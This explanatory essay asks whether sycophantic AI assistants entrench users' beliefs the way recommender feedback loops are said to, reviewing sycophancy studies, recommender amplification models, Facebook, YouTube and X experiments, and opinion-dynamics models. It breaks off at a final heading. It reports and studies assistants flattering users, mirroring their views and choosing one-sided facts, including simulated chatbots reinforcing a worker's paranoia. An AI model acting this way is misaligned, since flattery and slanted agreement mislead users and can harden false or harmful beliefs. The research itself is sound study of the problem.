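# Does an AI assistant that agrees with its users entrench their beliefs? Sycophancy compared with recommender feedback loops

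## The claim that an agreeing assistant works like a recommender

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often agree with users more than the evidence warrants, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Recommender systems choose which videos, posts or products each person sees, learn from what the person clicks, and choose again. Critics have long argued that this cycle strengthens people's existing tastes, and many researchers now expect an agreeing assistant to strengthen beliefs in the same way. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, surveyed 249 researchers in the social and computer sciences about an experiment on AI advice, and 82.3% predicted that the advice would push people with opposite leanings further apart.

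A workplace example shows how this might happen. In *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025), a simulated worker tells a chatbot, "I noticed my team didn't invite me to lunch yesterday," asks whether it was deliberate, and admits that they may be overthinking it. Suppose the chatbot replies that the worry makes sense because people seldom forget a colleague by accident. The worker then remembers a meeting that went ahead without them, and the chatbot calls it a pattern. After a third reply of this kind, they are discussing how to deal with hostile colleagues without having learned why the worker wasn't invited to lunch.

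Even a careful reasoner could end up convinced this way. Suppose the worker starts out 30% sure of being shunned and treats each reply as an independent judgement from an impartial friend who is right about such things 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, each agreement multiplies the odds by 7/3. Three agreements raise the worker's confidence from 30% to 50%, then 70%, then 84%. But if the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the worker was being shunned, the correct multiplier is 1, and the worker should have stayed at 30%.

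Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 ten-turn conversations that began with the lunch. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, played the worker, another played the chatbot, and a third rated each message for paranoia. A more paranoid message from the chatbot predicted a more paranoid one from the worker, and vice versa. No people took part, and the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. The simulation therefore shows that the loop can occur in text between two models, but it doesn't show that the loop occurs in people.

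### Forms of sycophancy

The narrowest form of sycophancy is agreement with an opinion that the user has stated. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, suggest an easy test, which is to ask a chatbot whether films are getting longer and then whether they are getting shorter. It will probably say yes to both. The sign of sycophancy is that the answer changes when the user's view does, since agreement with a correct claim may only reflect accuracy. In the extreme case, called mirroring, the assistant answers with whatever position the user has just taken.

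An assistant can also validate a user's feelings or conduct without endorsing any claim. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this social sycophancy in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, and define it as affirmation of the user's actions, perspectives and self-image. In their example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant answers "You did what's right for you", which contradicts the user's statement but flatters the user. A test that only checks for agreement with explicit claims would miss this kind of reply, and there is often no outside fact to check it against.

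Sycophancy is hardest to spot when every statement is true. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) imagine a user with doubts about the flu shot on a day with two relevant headlines. One reports a study that found no link between vaccines and autism, and the other reports a child's severe allergic reaction to this year's shot. An impartial chatbot would be equally likely to mention either. A "factual" sycophant mentions the allergic reaction, which supports the user's doubts, and a fact-checker would find no errors in its replies.

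These forms may have different effects. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, attributed the effect of agreeing chatbots on people's attitudes to the one-sided presentation of facts, and people's enjoyment of the chatbots to validation. If that is right, validation brings users back to a chatbot whose selective facts change their beliefs.

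### From clicks to conversation

A recommender keeps a profile of each user, which is a running estimate of what that user likes, and shows the items that score highest against it. The user clicks on some of them, the clicks update the profile, and the next selection includes more items like those. Someone who watches slightly more videos about strict dieting than about cooking will soon see mostly dieting videos.

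So far only the selection of videos has changed. The viewer may see more dieting videos without liking them any more than before. Eli Pariser named this narrowing of exposure the "filter bubble". Preference amplification also requires exposure to strengthen the taste itself. Several mathematical models of recommenders include that step, and *When Algorithms Mirror Minds* (2025) lists some in which preferences drift toward extremes.

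In a conversation, the assistant's reply corresponds to the recommended item. The click has two plausible counterparts, the view the user states in the next message and the user's decision to come back another day. The stated view is much more informative than the decision to return, and it is less ambiguous than a click. Someone might click on a dieting video out of conviction, curiosity or boredom, but a user who types "my colleagues are shutting me out" has told the assistant exactly what agreeing would mean.

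Within a single conversation, the conversation itself serves as the profile. The model receives the whole exchange again at every turn, as Dohnány and colleagues explain, so a suspicion from the first message is still part of the input when the model writes its tenth reply, even though the model itself has not changed. Across conversations, stored memory serves as the profile. Many assistants now keep notes on their users. In *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Zewe reports that researchers at MIT and Penn State found that such features often make a model more agreeable over long conversations, or more inclined to mirror the user's point of view. *MemBubble* (2026) tested memory systems on 1,000 cases drawn from real conversations and found that replies became less varied across several models, an effect it likens to the filter bubble. This finding does not show whether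 users' beliefs changed.

### Who draws the comparison

Sharma, Liao and Xiao's *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024) was among the first papers to apply the worry about filter bubbles to language models. Dohnány and colleagues later described a "single-person echo chamber", in which users meet their own interpretations in amplified form and mistake them for outside confirmation. In Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025), the psychologist Luc LaFreniere explicitly compared AI with social media. Cheng and colleagues instead draw a lesson from social media about incentives, which is that a company that optimizes for immediate satisfaction may damage its users' long-term well-being.

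*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed version of this claim. It calls the echo chambers of recommender systems "the closest analogy" to lock-in, a state in which some set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives dwindle. The process extends beyond one person's chats and runs through training. A model learns beliefs from what people write, repeats them to its users, and then learns again from users it has already influenced. People take the model for an independent source, although part of what they hear is their own opinion coming back, so they count that opinion twice.

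Qiu and colleagues also point out a limit to the analogy. A recommender optimizes for each user separately, while developers tune language models mostly to the preferences of all users together. A loop that passes through everyone's data should draw a whole population toward the same beliefs, while a loop confined to one person's conversations should drive people with opposite leanings apart. Qiu and colleagues accordingly look for a loss of diversity across the population. They argue that personalization would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. They also treat the effect of recommenders as unsettled, citing studies that found echo-chamber effects, studies that did not, and reviews that reached no definite conclusion.

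The *Financial Times*' data editor argues that AI tends to move users toward mainstream consensus and expert judgement, while social media moves them toward the fringes, according to Semafor's *Sycophantic AI might make us meaner, research suggests* (2026). He reasons that social media platforms profit from attention and can blame the content on their users, whereas AI companies' customers usually want facts. There is some evidence that AI moves people toward the middle. Research cited in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) found that the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions rose by nearly 70% after prolonged exposure to language models.

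### Where the two technologies differ

The user of an assistant chooses the subject. A video site can create new interests by showing people topics they never asked about. An assistant mostly answers what people raise, so any amplification begins with a belief the user already cares about enough to type. Users can ask for the other side at any moment, but people tend to search for what they already suspect, so letting them choose the subject may strengthen the feedback loop. Batista and Griffiths cite research in which people looked up "caffeine health risks" when "caffeine health effects" would have served them better, and did not notice the slant. Sharma and colleagues found that people put more biased queries to a conversational search system than to an ordinary web search.

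Assistants also write their replies, while recommenders select from existing items. An assistant can therefore produce an agreeable answer to a belief that only one person in the world holds, even if nobody has published anything supporting it. *When the Loop Closes* (2026) describes the model as reflecting and elaborating the user's own ideas. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) similarly found that chatbots rephrased and extrapolated from what users said, in logs from users who reported harm. But an assistant can also include a counterargument in an otherwise friendly answer, while a recommender has to show the opposing view as a separate item, which the user may skip. Whether assistants elaborate users' beliefs more than they challenge them is an empirical question.

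### Four links in the loop

The claim is that the assistant agrees with the user, the agreement changes the user, the user then states a stronger view or returns for more agreement, and the effect builds up over turns and sessions. Each of these steps could be false even if the others are true.

An assistant can agree with its users without changing their beliefs. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, ran an experiment on controversial topics with 266 participants, most of whom debated a chatbot. The chatbot's stance moved substantially toward the participant's, but the participants' own opinions barely moved. Counting the chatbot's agreeing replies would therefore have greatly overstated its effect on their opinions.

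A change in a user's opinion creates a feedback loop only if it alters what the person says or asks next, and that in turn alters the assistant's reply. Someone whose opinion shifts three points after one conversation and then stays there has been persuaded in the ordinary way.

Experiments on whether sycophancy makes people want to return to an assistant have found different results, but they also made different comparisons. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants were 13% more likely to say they would return to a sycophantic model than to one that disapproved of their conduct. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary assistant, which was already fairly sycophantic, with one instructed to be more sycophantic, and people were somewhat less willing to use the more sycophantic one again. Both findings can be true if people dislike criticism but already get enough flattery. *The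 Granularity Gap* (2026) describes a cycle in which a user with an inflated self-image repeatedly returns for affirmation, but its evidence is an audit of replies from Google's Gemini models, which cannot show whether users returned.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) states that influence accumulates when the effect of one message outlasts the wait for the next. Suppose each agreeing reply pushes a user one point along some scale, and half of any push survives until the next reply. The total is then 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never exceeds 2. If nine-tenths survives, the limit is 10. The total can grow without limit only if nothing fades or if the pushes get larger as the user's statements get stronger.

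### What it means for a belief to get stronger

Suppose a woman rates her support for gun control at 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral. If conversations with an assistant move her to 80, her position has become more extreme, which is called extremization. If she stays at 70 but her confidence in that rating rises from 60% to 85%, she has gained certainty. Entrenchment shows only when she encounters counter-evidence. A good article against gun control might once have lowered her rating from 70 to 55, but after a month of talking with an assistant that agrees with her, the same article lowers it only to 66. Her belief has become harder to change, even if her rating and confidence were unchanged until she read the article.

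A fair test of any of these needs a comparison group that did not use the assistant. For extremization, Conlon and Schwardmann measure the gap between people who lean opposite ways. If the two sides would average 65 and 35 without the assistant, averages of 70 and 30 after using it are divergence, and 60 and 40 are convergence.

| Outcome | Counts for the prediction | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
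| Extremization | Opposite-leaning users end further apart than similar people without the assistant | The gap stays the same or narrows |
| Certainty | Confidence rises even among people who are wrong | Confidence stays flat, or rises only where accuracy does |
| Entrenchment | The same counter-evidence moves users less than it moves non-users | It moves them as much or more |

An assistant can make people more certain without pushing their positions further apart. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary assistant brought opposite-leaning people's choices closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, while increasing their confidence that they had chosen well. Their accuracy also improved on tasks with a correct answer, so some of that confidence was justified. Batista and Griffiths worry about unjustified confidence, where a person grows surer of a hypothesis without getting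 closer to the truth. On yes-or-no questions, the distinction between position and certainty largely disappears, because moving from 70% to 95% belief changes both. Chandra and colleagues model this type of question.

An ideal reasoner's beliefs become more entrenched as they become more certain. In the model by Qiu and colleagues, agents weight each belief by its precision, a measure of how narrow its margin of error is. New evidence of precision 1 moves a belief of precision 4 by a fifth of the distance between them, and a belief of precision 9 by only a tenth. People don't always follow this pattern. Some give up a belief they were very sure of at the first good objection, while others hold on to views they would call tentative. A rise in certainty is thus weak evidence of entrenchment, though writers on sycophancy often use "certainty" and "entrenchment" interchangeably. Mehta and colleagues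 use "belief entrenchment" to mean the influence of a person's earlier messages on that person's later ones. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, interprets a 2.68-point rise in extremity and a 4.04-point rise in certainty, reported by Rathje and colleagues, as "further entrenchment". Neither figure measures how those people responded when later given a reason to reconsider.

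## What recommender models prove about amplification, and how platforms compare

Comparing assistants with recommenders is only useful if recommenders strengthen the tastes they serve. Computer scientists have built mathematical models in which this happens, and in each model the effect comes from the assumption that seeing something people like makes them like it more. Most experiments that tested for such changes in real users of Facebook, YouTube and X have found small effects or none.

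### Interest that grows with each click

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user's interest in an item as a single number, μ. A large positive μ means strong interest and a large negative μ means dislike. The user's chance of clicking on the item rises with μ, from 50% at μ = 0 to 73% at μ = 1 and 95% at μ = 3. A click raises μ by a small amount δ, and passing over the item lowers μ by the same amount.

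Suppose δ is 0.01 and the user starts at μ = 1. They click 73% of the time, so each showing raises μ by 0.73 × 0.01 − 0.27 × 0.01 on average, or about 0.0046. As μ rises, the user clicks more often and the average gain approaches 0.01. If the user starts at μ = −1, μ falls at the same rate. Gains and losses balance only at μ = 0, and a few chance clicks can move μ away from 0.

Jiang and colleagues call interests "degenerate" when they move arbitrarily far from where they began. The degeneracy is weak if interests at some time pass any given distance from their starting point but may come back, and strong if they eventually stay beyond that distance.

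Weak degeneracy requires only some level of interest above which a rise is always possible and below which a fall is always possible. This is a much milder result than it sounds. For example, a taste might usually drift back toward neutral but have a one-in-ten chance of a small step outward at every showing, however strong it already is. Given unlimited time, it will eventually take enough outward steps in a row to pass any limit, so it is weakly degenerate even though it spends nearly all its time close to neutral.

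Strong degeneracy is closer to what critics of recommenders fear. It requires that, on average, each showing raises interest by at least some fixed amount once interest is high enough, and lowers it once interest is low enough. There must also be a limit on how much a single showing can change interest.

In a version of the model without chance, interest follows the rule μ(t+1) = (1+k)μ(t) + b, where k is the fraction of current interest that each showing adds and b is a constant push. If b = 0 and k = 0.05, each showing multiplies interest by 1.05, so interest doubles after about 14 showings, quadruples after about 28, and is more than 100 times its starting value after 100. If b = 0 and k = −0.05, interest halves about every 14 showings and fades toward zero.

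When b is not zero, the model has a tipping point at −b/k. With k = 0.05 and b = −0.05, the tipping point is 1, and repeatedly showing the same item to two fairly similar users can move them further apart. A user who starts at 1.2 reaches about 1.4 after 14 showings and keeps rising, while a user who starts at 0.8 falls to about 0.6 and keeps falling.

All of this depends on the sign of k. If k lies between −2 and 0, interest settles at a finite level whatever the recommender does. Jiang and colleagues do not measure k in real people. They conclude that a user's own psychology determines whether their interests degenerate, and that the recommender can only speed up or slow down the process.

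Their simulations include some users' interests that should not degenerate. They draw δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01, and when δ is negative, each click lowers interest, as if the user were tiring of the item. The paper states that interest goes to infinity for every item, but its theorem on strong degeneracy supports this only for items with a positive δ.

### Why accuracy makes it worse

If some tastes are self-reinforcing, an accurate recommender makes them grow faster. It shows the items the user likes most, the user probably clicks on them, and the clicks keep those items at the top of the list. Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders, each choosing five items at a time from a pool of 100 for 5,000 rounds. Interests degenerated fastest under a recommender given the rate at which each interest would grow, followed by one given the user's exact current interests, two standard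 algorithms that learn from clicks, and finally random selection. Under every recommender except the random one, the user soon saw little besides the same five items.

Adding a small amount of noise to the recommender that had access to the user's current interests sped up degeneration, because the noise led it to recommend items whose appeal grew faster than that of the items it had favored before. Only larger amounts of noise slowed degeneration.

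A growing pool of items can prevent degeneration. With a fixed pool and endless showings, at least one item must be shown an unlimited number of times. If new items arrive at least in proportion to the number of showings, the recommender can retire each item after, say, ten showings, before the user's interest in it changes much. But the recommender has to show the new items. In the simulations, random selection and an algorithm that always tries new items first more or less stopped the degeneration, even when the pool grew slowly. The recommender with perfect knowledge of current interests caused degeneration however fast the pool grew.

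This remedy also assumes that items are unrelated. If a user has a growing taste for dieting videos in general, a new video about strict dieting strengthens that taste as much as an old one would.

### A recommender that learns while the user drifts

*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) presents a model in which items share features, as they do in real recommenders. A list of numbers, u, records how much the user values each feature, and another list, x, records how much of each feature an item has. To score an item, the system multiplies the two numbers for each feature and adds the results. If a user values comedy at 0.8 and violence at −0.5, a film with 1 for comedy and 0.6 for violence scores 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The system converts this score into a predicted 62% chance that the user will like the film.

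The system picks items by a rule called softmax, which makes the chance of choosing an item proportional to e^(β × score). A higher β makes the system favor high scores more strongly. An item that scores 1 is about 7.4 times as likely to be chosen as an item that scores 0 when β = 2, but only about 1.6 times as likely when β = 0.5.

The user's true chance of liking an item is higher than predicted when the score is positive and lower when the score is negative. The gap depends on a "drift function", r(z) = Kz·exp(−z²), where z is the score and K, about 2.33, sets the maximum of r to 1. The drift is zero for items the user feels neutral about, peaks at a score of about 0.7, and fades at higher scores because people with firm opinions change little. The model multiplies r by the user's sensitivity, γ, and by the room left before the probability reaches 0 or 1. With γ = 0.5, the true chance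 that the user likes the comedy is 79%, compared with the predicted 62%.

After each reaction, the system corrects its estimate of u. The user has liked the comedy more often than predicted, so the estimate rises. But the model defines the user's true liking relative to the system's estimate, so the true liking rises too and a gap remains. In the simplest case, with one item, one feature and a learning rate of 1, the expected estimate goes from 0.5 to 0.67 and then to 0.84.

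Kalimeris and colleagues prove that if the items vary along every feature, this process has only one fixed point, meaning a value of u that stays the same on average after feedback. That point is zero, which describes a user with no preferences. For any other user, u keeps moving away from zero because the vector gets longer at every step.

Each item pushes u toward itself if its score is positive and away from itself if its score is negative. The expected change in u is the sum of c(u·x)x over all items, where u·x is the score and every c is positive. The dot product of this change with u is the sum of c(u·x)², which is positive because squares cannot be negative and at least one score is not zero. The change therefore points partly in the same direction as u, so adding it must make u longer.

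But the growth can be extremely slow, because the drift fades quickly at high scores. In the single-item case, a user with a score of 3 gains only about 0.00002 at the next step. Kalimeris and colleagues leave the rate of growth as an open question. They ran simulations on 100,000 artificial items and on real film and music ratings. In these simulations, u kept growing over several hundred rounds, and the predicted chance of liking each item moved toward 0 or 1.

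They also simulated users who initially leaned toward a rare type of content, such as material that breaks a platform's rules. The recommender became steadily more likely to show them this content, even when it made up only 0.1% of all items. Ordinary items that resembled this content acted as a "bridge" that drew recommendations toward it.

### What happens without drift

If the drift is zero, the amplification disappears. The true chance that the user likes the comedy is now 62%, as the system predicted. Likes push the estimate up and dislikes push it down, but on average they cancel out. The same is true of every other item and every value of β, so even a recommender that overwhelmingly favors high-scoring items has no systematic effect on the user's preferences, though it still creates a filter bubble.

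The model therefore shows what follows if exposure strengthens tastes, but it provides no evidence that exposure does so. The assumption is also strong, because it requires the user's true preferences to always lie a little further out than the system's estimate, however far that estimate has already moved.

Kalimeris and colleagues also report an experiment on Facebook, where three of the four researchers worked. They identified users for whom more than 25% of the videos seen over a week contained borderline nudity, which was mild and did not break Facebook's rules. For about 37,000 of these users, the researchers multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. They left recommendations unchanged for another 37,000. Over three weeks, the first group saw less and less of this material compared with the second, and its overall interaction with content, such as likes and comments, rose by up to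 2%.

The users became slightly more active when Facebook showed them fewer of these videos, so it may have been showing them more than they wanted. If recommendations had created a strong appetite for the videos, the users might have become less active. But the experiment measured views and interactions, not whether the users' taste for the videos had grown before the change or shrunk after it.

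### Preferences that turn toward an item

In the models described so far, interest can grow without limit. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, instead treat preferences as a direction. They represent the user and an item as arrows p and q, each of length 1. The user's liking for the item is the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

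When the user consumes the item, p changes to p + η(p·q)q, where p·q is the cosine of the angle between p and q, and η sets the size of the step. The model then rescales the result to length 1. This turns p toward the item if the user likes it and away if the user dislikes it, which is a form of biased assimilation.

Each step multiplies the part of p that lies along q by 1 + η and leaves the part at right angles to q alone. The rescaling does not affect the ratio between the two parts, which is the tangent of the angle, so the tangent shrinks by a factor of 1 + η each time. Suppose η is 0.1 and the cosine starts at 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees with a tangent of 1.73. After ten servings of the item, the tangent is 1.73/1.1¹⁰, or 0.67. The angle has fallen to 34 degrees and the cosine has risen to about 0.83. After 20 servings, the cosine is about 0.97. (The formula that the paper prints for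 a constant step size would give only 0.68 after ten servings, because its exponent is half as large as it should be. The recursion in the paper's proof gives 0.83.)

If the recommender keeps showing the same item, the preferences of a user who starts out liking it even slightly will end up pointing straight at it, and those of a user who starts out disliking it will end up pointing the opposite way. The recommender therefore needs very little information about the user. It can pick any item the user mildly likes and show it forever, and its total loss in ratings, compared with a perfect recommender, never exceeds a fixed amount. This result depends on the positive feedback in the update rule, which raises the user's liking for the item each time they consume it. An item that already points in exactly the same direction as the user's preferences doesn't change them, which matters for an assistant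 that echoes its user.

This kind of personalization can make some users' preferences more alike and push others' further apart. Suppose the available items point at 0 and 90 degrees, and each user sees only the nearer one. Users who start at 5 and 15 degrees both end up at 0, while users who start at 40 and 50 degrees end up 90 degrees apart. Dean and Morgenstern call the loss of variety around each item "mode collapse" and distinguish it from polarization across the whole population.

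They also show that a recommender can keep a user's preferences roughly where they are. If the user's tastes lie between several items, the recommender can choose among those items at random, in proportions that make their pulls balance. Always showing the closest item doesn't work, because the user still drifts toward it. The proof requires a suitable set of items and assumes that the user's sensitivity to each new item declines over time.

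Boredom works against all of these loops. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people quickly tire of recommendations that are too similar, and describe this as negative feedback. Someone who has watched nine dieting videos may want the tenth less than the first. Whether boredom or growing enthusiasm has the stronger effect depends on how people behave, and can't be determined from the models.

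### The amplification paradox

Researchers have often studied YouTube by sending bots to follow its recommendations. These audits have found that watching partisan or conspiratorial videos leads to more recommendations of the same kind. But records of real people's browsing show that viewers mostly reach extreme videos without recommendations, such as through links on other websites. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, ask why a recommender that favors extreme content doesn't drive people to consume it.

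One simulation had 600 users, ranging from far left to far right, and 600 items on five political topics. Far-left and far-right items appealed strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. The recommender offered each user 20 items that similar users had consumed.

Some of the simulated users picked at random from these recommendations, as a bot might. Wherever they started, they saw more and more extreme content. For users who began with one far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to about 17% in 20 steps. Other users chose according to their tastes, and among them, those who started in the center were rarely offered extreme items.

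Horta Ribeiro and colleagues measured amplification by comparing what users consumed with what they would have consumed if they had chosen freely from the whole catalog. For example, the recommender amplified left-wing items if a user chose them 50% of the time with the recommender but would have chosen them 25% of the time without it. By this measure, when users followed their tastes, the recommender on average reduced the consumption of extreme content because few users wanted it. The researchers note that the same could happen with a harmless niche subject such as Japanese carpentry.

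The researchers ran the simulation with only one set of parameters and compared it to an "existence proof" that this explanation is possible. The model explains how a recommender can offer extreme videos without making people watch them. But because the simulated users' tastes never change, it can't show whether watching such videos strengthens people's taste for them.

People's consumption can narrow too slowly to show up in a single measurement. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated recommenders using purchase records from Amazon and listening records from the music site Last.fm. At the end of the simulations, users who more often followed recommendations appeared to have more varied consumption. But when the rate of following recommendations was held fixed, each user's consumption became less varied over time under every recommender tested.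 This narrowing, too, can happen without tastes growing stronger.

### Experiments on real feeds

In the largest test of like-minded content, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 consenting Facebook users for three months around the 2020 US presidential election, and published the results as *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. For about half of these users, Facebook lowered the ranking of posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning. Like-minded sources then supplied 36.2% of what they saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Sources with no clear leaning made up most of the difference, while the share from the other side rose from 20.7% to 27.9%.

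The researchers found no measurable change in any of eight outcomes, including ideological extremity, belief in false claims and affective polarization, which is the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and toward the other one. Seven of the estimates were no larger than 0.03 standard deviations, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any outcome. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, 0.12 standard deviations would be 3 points. None of 272 estimates for subgroups, such as people with more extreme views or less political knowledge, was statistically significant.

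Facebook feeds may contain too little politics for the change to matter. Nyhan and colleagues found that political posts made up about 7% of what the median user saw, and that only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources. Users in the treatment group also partly resisted the change, as they were more likely than the control group to engage with the like-minded posts they did see.

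Liu, Hu and colleagues tested recommendations more directly in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025). They built a copy of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants, using videos about gun control and the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, participants watched an opening video and then chose each following video from four recommendations. A slanted version offered three videos from the same side as the last one and one from the other side, while a balanced version offered two from each side. Participants watched up to five videos and spent an average of 23 minutes on the site, according to *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube* from Penn's Computational Social Science Lab.

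The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable polarizing effect on their attitudes. The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" by comparing sequences in which each video was more extreme than the last with sequences in which all the videos were equally extreme. It again found no substantial effect on attitudes. The opening video did affect the views of moderates, so the measurements could detect some changes. Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news but did not detectably affect their attitudes.

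### When the feed did change opinions

An experiment on X found an effect that these studies would have missed. In 2023, X's users could choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that reordered those posts and added others. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. 4,965 people completed the study.

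Among people using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm ended up with views on policy and current events that were 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than those of people who did not switch. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Among people already using the algorithm, switching it off had no significant effect on their views.

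The accounts people followed may explain this difference. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and people who switched to it began to follow such accounts and kept following them, so turning the algorithm off would not have removed those posts from their feeds. The researchers found that these users' chronological feeds would have contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. This feedback loop does not require people to like each post more than the last.

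The results only partly resemble preference amplification. The algorithm promoted conservative posts to Democrats as well as to Republicans and Independents, so it was not just giving people more of what they already believed. But the change in views appeared mainly among Republicans and Independents, while Democrats barely moved. If that pattern is real, the two groups moved further apart on policy. The sample was too small to test the pattern reliably, and Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on party identification or affective polarization. People who choose a chronological feed may also respond to the algorithm differently from other users.

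Gauthier and colleagues contrast their results with an independent experiment on X, in which researchers used a browser extension to move posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility toward the other party up or down in people's feeds. This changed affective polarization. In a 2025 reaction to the experiment, published by Science Media Centre Spain, one researcher argued that changing how much people see of each side often does little, while changing how much hostility they see has a measurable effect. The researcher also urged caution, because the experiment measured only short-term effects and took place at the most heated stage of the 2024 US election, among people whose feeds were already full of politics.

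### How much a null result rules out

The Facebook and YouTube studies are good evidence against large, rapid effects on the average user. Half an hour of slanted recommendations does not noticeably radicalize most people, and neither does spending three months on an ordinary Facebook feed rather than one with a third less like-minded content. The studies compared more slanted feeds with less slanted ones, so they do not show what would have happened if people had stayed off the platforms. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated their Facebook accounts became less politically polarized.

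Removing like-minded content is also a weak test of the models. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, a user who has reached a cosine of 0.97 with an item stays there if the item disappears, because nothing in the update rule moves the user's preferences back. The model therefore predicts little change when a platform removes content that has already shifted its users' preferences. Nyhan and colleagues chose to reduce like-minded content rather than increase it for ethical reasons, and acknowledge that increasing it might have had a larger effect. If long exposure had already produced most of the possible effect, people who had joined Facebook more recently should have responded differently, but the researchers found no sign that they did.

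Small effects could still add up over years if they last. Suppose like-minded content pushes people outward by 0.03 standard deviations every three months, which is well below the 0.12 that the Facebook study could rule out. If none of this faded, the total after five years would be 0.6 standard deviations, which is a large change. If half of it faded every three months, the total would never exceed 0.06. A three-month experiment is too short to show which of these happens.

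An average can also hide large effects on a few people. If recommendations moved 1% of users by a full standard deviation and left everyone else alone, the average would change by only 0.01 standard deviations, too little for any of these experiments to detect. The Facebook study's tests of separate groups would reveal such an effect only if the susceptible people were concentrated in one of those groups. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects on small, vulnerable groups or effects of long-term exposure.

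## What models predict when the assistant agrees with the user

Models make different predictions about whether an assistant's agreement strengthens a user's belief, because they assume different ways of responding to it. In some models, the user moves to the midpoint between their own view and the assistant's, so their belief doesn't change if the assistant already shares it. Other models assume that the user counts every agreeing reply as new evidence, in which case they can go from 50% confidence to near certainty in a dozen replies.

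### Users who average

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple rule for how opinions spread, in which each person repeatedly moves to a weighted average of their own view and the views they hear. Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, express an opinion as a number x from 0 to 1, where 1 is full support for a position and 0 is full support for its opposite. If s is the average view a person hears, and w is the weight they put on their own view relative to it, the averaging rule is

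x′ = (wx + s) / (w + 1)

With w = 1, a person at 0.60 who hears 0.80 moves to 0.70. With w = 3, they move only to 0.65.

If the assistant mirrors the user, s equals x, and the formula gives x′ = x. The user stays at 0.60 no matter how many replies they get or how much they trust the assistant.

Dandekar and colleagues prove more generally that averaging never polarizes a network of people. They measure disagreement by taking each pair of people who influence each other, squaring the difference between their opinions, multiplying it by the strength of their tie, and adding up the results. This total never rises under averaging, even if people listen almost entirely to others who agree with them.

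The theorem applies to this measure and to ties that are equally strong in both directions. Suppose half of a group of moderates listens to a stubborn extremist at 0 and the other half to one at 1. The two halves move apart, although each moderate gets closer to the extremist they listen to. Even then, nobody moves past the most extreme view they hear, and an assistant that mirrors the user never presents a view more extreme than the user's own.

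### Assistants that go a little further

Small departures from exact mirroring change the prediction. If each reply is a tenth further from neutral than the user's view, a user at 0.60 gets a reply at 0.61. With w = 1, the user's distance from neutral then grows by 5% per reply, moving them from 0.60 to 0.70 after 14 replies and 0.89 after 28. If each reply is instead a fifth closer to neutral than the user's view, the distance shrinks by 10% per reply and halves about every seven replies. An assistant that mostly agrees but adds some balance therefore moderates an averaging user, while one that exaggerates the user's view makes the same user more extreme. Raters scoring transcripts for sycophancy might well give both assistants high scores.

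An assistant's reply can easily be more one-sided than the user's own belief. A worker who is 60% sure that colleagues are avoiding them may get a reply that argues only for that suspicion. Dandekar and colleagues find the same problem in a model of a simple book recommender, where every book is either red or blue. The recommender always suggests the book most closely connected to the reader's collection, so a reader whose books are 60% red gets a red suggestion every time. This polarizes even readers who accept both colors equally readily. Another recommender picks a random book that the reader owns and suggests a similar one, so its suggestions match the reader's collection and are red 60% of the time. This polarizes only readers who are more likely to accept the color they already own more of.

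A person's original opinion may also limit how far their views move. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), a survey of such models, describes the Friedkin–Johnsen version of averaging, in which each person has a fixed private opinion and an expressed opinion that can change. A susceptibility parameter, λ, sets the weight of other people's views relative to the private opinion. Suppose λ is 0.5, the private opinion is 0.60, and the assistant again exaggerates the user's expressed view by a tenth. The expressed view then rises to about 0.61 and stays there. It keeps getting more extreme only if λ is above about 0.91, which means the user's original opinion has almost no influence on the view they express.

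### Direction and strength

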